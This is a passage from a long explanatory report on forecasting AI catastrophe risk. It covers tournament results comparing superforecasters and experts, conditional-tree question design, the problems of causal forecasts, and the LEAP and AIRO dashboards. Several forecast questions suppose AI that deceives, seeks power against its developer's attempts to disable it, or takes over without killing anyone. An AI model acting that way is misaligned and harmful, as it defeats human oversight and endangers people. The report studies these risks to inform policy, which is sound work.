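| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are medians.)

This breakdown helps to separate the effect of the outcome from that of the deadline, which Karger's comparison of 2100 with the next thousand years couldn't do. If the outcome is widened but the deadline stays at 2100, the concerned group's estimate goes from more than a hundred times the sceptics' to less than five times. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from about 20 to 27. It narrows to 10 only with the longer deadline, for which the totals are 40% and 30%.

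The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about more than dates. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that people would use AI to make life miserable (4% against 2%).

The two groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. They differed this much even though both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics expected AI to take a long time to master the remaining tasks, and thought it would need much better robots to gain power in the physical world. They also saw a 20% chance, compared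 with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, either because of its cost or because they had agreed not to.

Many sceptics considered their own numbers alarming. One saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". If that is right, a government could do a lot without knowing which group to believe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

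One reader of the results drew a harsher conclusion, writing that if an argument can't move a group of intelligent people with good records anywhere near your view, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The reader would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1–2%. The strength of that sign depends on whether people with good records in general forecasting are also good judges of AI, and in 2023 there was very little evidence on that.

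### Who saw the AI progress coming?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the answers with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

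| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

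The experts had expected a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, so their forecasts were about five and ten years too late.

On each result, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. It is safer to treat the four results as one big surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three to one, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had started out trusting both groups equally should now strongly prefer the experts on AI progress.

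The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

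Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

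### Accuracy and fear were unrelated

The Institute then checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate quarter of participants still disagreed about extinction, and they were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to settle the dispute by finding the forecasters with the best track records and adopting their p(doom).

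It also weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI in particular. Robins gave their estimate 60% of the weight in reaching his own estimate of 17%, and Carlsmith lowered his slightly after hearing from them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years. They were less accurate than the experts on AI progress since 2022, and no more accurate across all subjects. A reader who gives extra weight to their 0.38% estimate now needs a reason other than their track record.

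The experts were less surprised by the maths medal, which is some evidence that they understand how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show that their 3% estimate is right. The collaboration suggests that much of the dispute was about whether very powerful AI, which both groups expected this century, would try to kill people and whether people could stop it. Benchmark scores don't test either question. In the original tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators, so the results were never likely to favour one group over the other.

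A correlation near zero is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because with only 38 questions, many of them easy, luck can hide real differences in skill. A relationship might appear as more questions resolve. One reader of the tournament's results pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that shared social circles might explain the difference.

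The substitute score also looks doubtful. People who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of every risk, but people who predicted real events well did not. An organiser who relied on the substitute in 2023 would have had a reason to favour the less worried forecasters, and the first real outcomes did not support that preference.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration have the same deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues write that even if one side turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030, it is still an open question how far to trust that side about 2100. The Institute has also set up a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts about AI will resolve much sooner.

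## Conditional trees: choosing questions whose answers would change minds

While the Forecasting Research Institute was looking for cruxes in the 2023 collaboration, it was also testing a more methodical way to find questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the method in *Conditional Trees*, an August 2024 working paper. They argue that forecasting research has put most of its effort into finding accurate forecasters and very little into deciding what to ask them.

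### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They found the experts through funders and colleagues. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. The researchers chose the superforecasters so that the group would include some lower estimates.

Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction again defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The interviewer then asked what event by an early date, often 2030, would raise this estimate the most. The event had to be at least 10% likely, though many people still proposed dramatic events with very low probabilities. After choosing an event, the person estimated the probability of extinction again, supposing that the event had happened, then repeated the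 process for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. There was a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions.

The result is a *conditional tree*, a simple kind of Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events whose links show how the probability of one event depends on others. In the paper's made-up example, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5, bringing it to 1.75 times the starting chance. In the AI trees, every branch ends in a probability of extinction.

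Staff then turned the interviewees' ideas into questions with resolution criteria. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist would. The resulting question can resolve positively by 2030 in five ways, such as AI systems keeping 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Another expert named the APS systems from Carlsmith's report. The resulting question resolves positively if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that one exists.

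### What an answer is worth

The interviews led to 75 questions, too many to study closely, so McCaslin and colleagues needed a way to rank them. The arithmetic behind their measure is easiest to follow with an example.

Mira, an invented forecaster, puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI system causes a week-long national blackout by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 25%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 5%. These figures are consistent, because they average back to where she started:

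0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%

If Mira had said that a blackout would raise her estimate to 50%, she would have contradicted herself, since 0.25 × 50% is 12.5%, which is already higher than her overall estimate. The superforecasters in the study often made this mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

Mira's estimate will move up by 15 points or down by 5, so the change she should expect, ignoring its direction, is:

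0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 points

A question about a more dramatic event can be much less useful. Suppose an event with a 1% chance of happening would raise her estimate to 50%. The expected change is only 0.8 points, because the event almost certainly won't happen, and her estimate will then barely move.

Percentage points are a poor measure for small risks, since going from 0.1% to 1% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 50.9%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use the *value of information*, which is the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score on the extinction question from learning the answer to the nearer one. If an answer moves someone from a probability *p* to a probability *q*, the gain is:

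D = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For Mira, D is 0.092 if the blackout happens and 0.017 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the value of information:

0.25 × 0.092 + 0.75 × 0.017 = 0.036

The most that she could gain is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction:

0.1 × ln(1/0.1) + 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.325

Dividing 0.036 by 0.325 gives 11%, the *percentage of maximum* value of information, which is the paper's main measure. This is the share of Mira's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. The figure for the rarer event, which has a 1% chance, is 1.6%. A percentage also allows a fairer comparison between worried people and sceptics, because someone who starts at 0.1% can gain at most about a fortieth of what Mira can.

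A related measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much two people, such as Blake and Yael, should expect an answer to reduce their disagreement.

### Nine times as informative as the popular questions

Eight sceptical superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. Staff used these quick forecasts, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views, to make a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold. These are the top five questions from the interviews and three of the ten from the platforms:

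| Question | Source | Deadline | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
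| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts expect extinction-level pathogens to become possible and cheap to make | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| AI passes the strict Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |
| AI reaches "human-machine intelligence parity" | Platforms | 2040 | 0.14% |

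Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The platforms had not been trying to find questions that were informative in this sense. People enjoy forecasting whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, but the superforecasters gave that question a score of 0.00%. Metaculus forecasters gave the parity question a 96% chance, but a positive answer would have made almost no difference to the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk.

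The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had already done well in a first round of ratings, partly by the same eight people, while staff chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, staff added two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of that first round. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best of the popular ones. Two questions are weak evidence, but the result suggests that an hour with an expert doesn't guarantee a good question and that much of the interview questions' advantage came from the filtering.

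One superforecaster's answers also had a large effect. They saw a 0.5% chance of AI shutting people out of banking, voting and so on, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That event therefore accounted for half of their total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scored 25% for them. Its average score for the other seven superforecasters was about 0.5%. Without this person's answer, the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold.

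In the quick round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given that question a score of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, the quick scores barely predicted the careful ones, with a correlation of 0.03. Every superforecaster's quick answers had implied a score of zero for the question about deep learning revenue, which then came second for 2030 in the careful round. The order of the 2030 questions therefore means very little, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. The scores for later deadlines were much more stable between rounds.

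Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 17%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The experts expected to learn far more from questions with deadlines in 2040 or later (5.9% of the maximum) than from those due by 2030 (0.63%), which suggests that the argument will be hard to settle soon.

### Four warnings at once

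McCaslin and colleagues asked how several surprises together would change people's estimates, which the 2023 collaboration had not done. They used four of the superforecasters' best questions, which give 16 possible combinations of answers. If all four events happened (the accidental deaths, the exclusion from everyday life, the power-seeking and the cheap pathogens), the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its original level. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3 times that level.

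By the time of this survey, in early 2024, their average estimate had already risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two people accounted for the increase, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. Both people roughly quadrupled their estimates without an answer to any of the four questions. On average, the superforecasters had expected the power-seeking event to multiply their estimates by only 2.4.

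### Nothing due until 2027

None of the questions in the careful ratings has reached its deadline. The earliest deadline is June 2027, for the question about OpenAI solving alignment. One question from the full set of 75 is due in 2026. It resolves positively if at least two of three things happen, such as journals publishing three review articles written entirely by AI, or businesses using three apps written entirely by AI. But that question wasn't shortlisted, so readers will learn little about the ratings from its answer.

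Some of the other questions could resolve early, but often only in one direction. A question about deceptive AI, for example, resolves positively as soon as a leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, but it can't resolve negatively until 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of a positive answer at 32% and the experts at 66%. Anyone who checked the trees before 2030 would therefore see a misleadingly high share of alarming answers.

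McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 answers are known, to see whether their estimates move as they predicted. Until then, the ratings only show what people think would change their minds. The Metaculus page for the project has ten questions and stays open until July 2100.

### Putting a policy in the condition

McCaslin and colleagues mostly wanted warning signs. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, had brought about 20 experts and professional forecasters together for two days to produce something closer to policy advice. The group started with four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a world that had deliberately stopped at roughly GPT-5-level AI to one in which humanity was extinct. They then chose events that would push the world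 towards each scenario and forecast how policies might affect those events. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

The software questions were about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly makes itself better. Participants had in mind programs such as Auto-GPT, which call a language model over and over and might learn to rewrite their own code. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without rules to stop models from calling themselves, and at 67% with those rules. Adding a ban on the open release of the most powerful models lowered their estimate to 60%. They gave the United States only a 7% chance of adopting the rules by 2027, and a 5% chance of adopting both the rules and the ban.

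Metaculus concluded that campaigning for such a policy could have a large effect. A question about the policy would score poorly on McCaslin and colleagues' measure, because a 7% chance of a 21-point fall doesn't change anyone's expectations much. But that is the wrong test for a policy, since a law that is unlikely to pass may still be worth campaigning for if it would work.

The larger problem is that the 67% applies to worlds in which the policy passes, and those worlds may differ from the others in more ways than the policy. In another forecast from the workshop, participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI by 2025 at 10%, but at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, meaning one serious enough for a senior official of a major power to express concern publicly. Someone who heard only that the United States had imposed limits should therefore have thought it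 more likely that such a catastrophe had occurred.

### When restrictions make the risk look higher

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them, AI is already visibly dangerous when the government decides whether to restrict it. Restriction reduces the risk of catastrophe by a third whether or not the danger is visible, but a worried government is much more likely to restrict AI:

| | Futures | Futures with a restriction | Risk with a restriction | Risk without one |
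|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is visible | 20 | 12 | 20% | 30% |
| Danger is not visible | 80 | 4 | 4% | 6% |

A perfect forecaster who answered the two conditional questions would say:

P(catastrophe | restriction) = (12 × 20% + 4 × 4%) / 16 = 16%

P(catastrophe | no restriction) = (8 × 30% + 76 × 6%) / 84 = 8.3%

Both answers are correct, but a minister who read them as advice would wrongly conclude that restricting AI doubles the risk. To find the effect of the restriction, we have to imagine the government imposing it in all 100 futures, however dangerous AI looks. The risk is then 7.2% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%). If the government never restricts AI, the risk is 10.8%. Researchers write the 7.2% risk as P(catastrophe | do(restriction)), where "do" means somebody imposes the condition from outside.

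McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. A warning sign can be useful without a causal link, as a smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't cause fires, but a tree alone doesn't show which policies would reduce the risk. For example, one question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. On average, a yes would multiply the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken a yes as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. Their lower estimates don't imply that sabotaging alignment research would make people safer.

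*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from politics. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes even if voting for Democrats doesn't hurt the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. Prediction markets can't simply use the causal question instead, because they have to pay out on events that people can observe.

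The forecasting company FutureSearch calls one AI-generated forecast with this fault "worse than useless" for a decision-maker, who may not realise that it rests on a correlation. It cites a 2022 essay by the blogger Dynomight that lists possible remedies, including randomising the decision. That would work because a restriction imposed by coin toss would not depend on how dangerous AI already looked, but no government is likely to regulate AI this way. FutureSearch's software has one function for conditional forecasts and, as *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains, another for choices that the user controls.

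Alexander prefers to solve this by adding more conditions, an idea he got from talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the example of the 100 futures, one extra condition is enough. A forecaster who considers the visible-danger futures separately will compare 20% with 30%, and 4% with 6%, and see that the restriction helps in both cases. Real decisions have many more complications, and even ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel. Alexander thinks AI forecasters could work through them cheaply, and he says they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

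This only works if the forecaster chooses the right conditions. Leaving out visible danger repeats the original mistake, and including something the policy itself changes creates a new one. For example, a forecaster who studies a limit on computing power but holds the size of the largest AI models constant would remove much of the effect they were trying to measure. Alexander says at least one company already tries something like his method, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

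### Replaying a game with one change

Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once, but a game can be replayed. In June 2026, Lee, Merrill and Karger introduced *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen later. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, and let it continue. In their pilots, they switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Because they make the change themselves, nothing in the game can have caused it, so the new outcome is a fair test of a causal forecast. They describe these pilots as demonstrations, too small to rank forecasters.

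A larger study in November, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), tested 24 AI models on ordinary conditional questions in Freeciv. The researchers continued each of eight games 1,000 times to count how often one event accompanied another. After making a forecast, each model learned one true fact about what happened next and could revise its answer. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often too far or not far enough. On average, the revisions did not make their forecasts more accurate.

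The models' starting estimates were a bigger problem. Their average error after revising was 0.119 on a version of the Brier score where 0 is perfect. Someone who ignored the new fact but knew the true original probability would have scored 0.015. Using the average from other games would have scored 0.064, which no model beat. This suggests that for AI risk, where nobody knows the original probability, a well-chosen condition can't make up for a poor first estimate.

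The November study used a simulated epidemic to test causal questions. Models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so they accounted for its effect to some degree. But vaccines are an easy case, because the instructions included the vaccine's effectiveness and any model's training data will have included a lot about epidemics.

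Another Freeciv test, *CivWorldBench* (2026), compared 11 language models and found that the models best at forecasting which events go together were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of a deliberate change. A good record on conditional questions may therefore be a poor reason to trust someone's causal forecasts.

Alexander thinks Freeciv can at least provide preliminary evidence, because the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world. Lee and colleagues are more cautious about how well skill in the game will transfer to the real world. The game's computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed rules, whereas AI companies facing a new restriction would hire lawyers, move abroad or look for a way around it.

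## Standing panels and dashboards that ask dated, conditional questions

People's predictions about how they will change their minds are only worth collecting if somebody later checks them. The Forecasting Research Institute can now return to the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in 2025 and surveys about once a month. The experts are AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. At launch, the panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies, and the Institute weights their answers to match the US population.

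For Wave 9, the panel's ninth survey, forecasters answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, again meaning that more than one person in ten dies within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. They also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two speeds of AI progress, and the Institute later published the overall figures:

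| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | about 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The slow and rapid scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one it is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than twelve, perhaps because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 has another 20 years to become dangerous by 2050.

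In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill one person in ten, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about the same thing at his fifth step.

The 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, which asked about the same death toll. These are different experts, and many of the earlier ones had links to effective altruism, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. If LEAP repeats the question to the same people in 2028, a change will be much easier to interpret.

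### Why the medians don't have to add up

Each forecaster's conditional answers must average to their overall answer, as Mira's did. LEAP has used three scenarios for the speed of progress (slow, moderate and rapid), one of which has to be the closest to what happens, so the sum for a catastrophe, C, is:

P(C) = P(slow) × P(C | slow) + P(moderate) × P(C | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(C | rapid)

This is the law of total probability.

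Group medians don't obey this law, even when everybody in the group does. Here are three invented forecasters, with only two speeds to keep the sums short:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chloe | 80% | 4% | 20% | 16.8% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |

Each person's overall risk is correct, but combining the medians in the bottom row gives 3% (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5%), not 1.8%. The median chance of rapid progress is Ben's and the other medians are Ana's, so the bottom row mixes two people's beliefs.

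If every forecaster thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, with moderate progress in between, the group's overall median must fall between its slow and rapid medians. All three rows of the LEAP table meet this condition. But we can't work out from the table how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If we ignore the moderate scenario, the 2050 row implies a 25% chance and the 2100 row implies 37.5%, although both rows are about the same few years of progress.

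The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Twenty-three per cent of what?

Murphy and colleagues had tried to find out how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Their white paper originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

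The two can differ a good deal. Adapting titotal's example, take someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to say it by mistake if it isn't. The average share they should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is the best answer because the organisers penalize the squared error. If they penalized the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Probably few people worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

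The Institute corrected the wording. Karger defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so only a question about the panel's votes can be scored. He also argued that the panel's collective verdict is more useful than that of one stubborn member who would say "rapid" whatever happened. He was frustrated that critics had focused on one question when each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, and suggested asking both questions, one to learn what people believe and the other to grade them, which would take very little extra effort.

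Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also complained that anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow" as the closest match. Even that scenario has household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities at well under 0.1%. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, but the objection still partly holds for robots.

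### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

Wave 9 also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about a disaster on this scale, although they had been the less worried group in the 2022 tournament.

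If such an event happens, both groups saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. People can therefore start to grade this forecast within a few years, though they will have to decide whether an event was AI-driven. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

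Equating LEAP's two thresholds, 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage, would value each life at $2 billion, so in practice the number of deaths will usually decide the question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would pass California's threshold but fall far short of LEAP's.

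MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much more alarming expert survey, a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends, where "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 10%. The LEAP experts' 16% by 2031 fits only the low end of that range. People often give higher totals when asked about each risk separately, and the intangible harms may account for some of the difference.

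In LEAP's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The Institute applied a clear rule correctly, but the forecast is an incomplete guide to whether governments will intervene, because it excludes even drastic restrictions on models that are already public.

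Data for checking the cybercrime forecasts will arrive even sooner. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031. But nobody will know which of the two 2026 forecasts to grade until it is clear which scenario 2030 resembles, several years after the FBI publishes the 2026 total.

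The panel's next survey was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a 10-year jump in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. A p(doom) doesn't include such gains, though a government deciding whether to slow AI down would want estimates of both the gains and the risk.

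### Four AI models, once a week

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI systems too. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk estimates by four leading AI models. The four are the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI, with at most one per model family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

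The models make new forecasts every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each one chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows all four forecasts and their unweighted median, which for four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two. These were the first results, next to the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions:

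| Event | AI models, 10 September | LEAP experts, May–June |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimate for AI by 2050 is three times the experts'. Subtracting the AI estimate from the estimate for all causes combined leaves the models with 2.5 percentage points for other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and the experts with 2.2. Subtracting medians is no more reliable than multiplying them, but the models and the experts seem to largely agree about the other dangers up to 2050 and disagree about AI.

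The models also gave a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months. Two months later Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. A takeover might kill nobody, but even if only one in ten killed a tenth of humanity within the year, his figure would imply a 1% risk of catastrophe, a hundred times the models' estimate.

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6% and neither exceeded 7.5%, so the three models other than Opus 5 were fairly close together, between 4.5% and 7.5%.

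The Institute will replace these models as better ones appear. If a model whose estimates agreed with those of the other three replaced Opus 5, the median could rise by as much as 1.5 points even if nothing in the world had changed. Readers who see the dashboard move can check whether it still uses the same four models.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Neither project's main definition of catastrophe counts a takeover that leaves everyone alive, as was also the case in the Institute's 2023 collaboration. In 2023, Christiano gave takeover a 22% chance, and half of that was for takeovers that don't kill most people within ten years. The definition also includes disasters few people would call doom, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 900 million people but from which humanity recovers within a generation.

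The Institute has partly dealt with this. AIRO has a separate question on whether AI will enable human disempowerment, so a bloodless takeover can count there, though it doesn't affect the 6%. Wave 9 included a question about one kind of political disaster. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

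Deaths are still much easier to count than disempowerment, which is a good reason to keep both questions and report their answers separately. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an outside dashboard, lists LEAP's 5% under p(doom) next to 10% from a survey of AI researchers, with a warning that the figures depend on what people are asked. LEAP's figure is for a tenth of humanity dying by 2100, and the survey's is for extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline, so neither event includes the other.

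AIRO also forecasts the total harm from smaller incidents, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI. These questions have several severity levels, each of which can be met by deaths, illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, a ratio of $2.2 million per death. That ratio is about 900 times lower than in LEAP's smaller question, so readers comparing the two need to check the thresholds as well as the word "harm".

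### Are four models four opinions?

The median of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical single forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. Taking the median helps less when the forecasters all make the same error. Two companies built all four of AIRO's original models, and all four will have learned from much of the same text.

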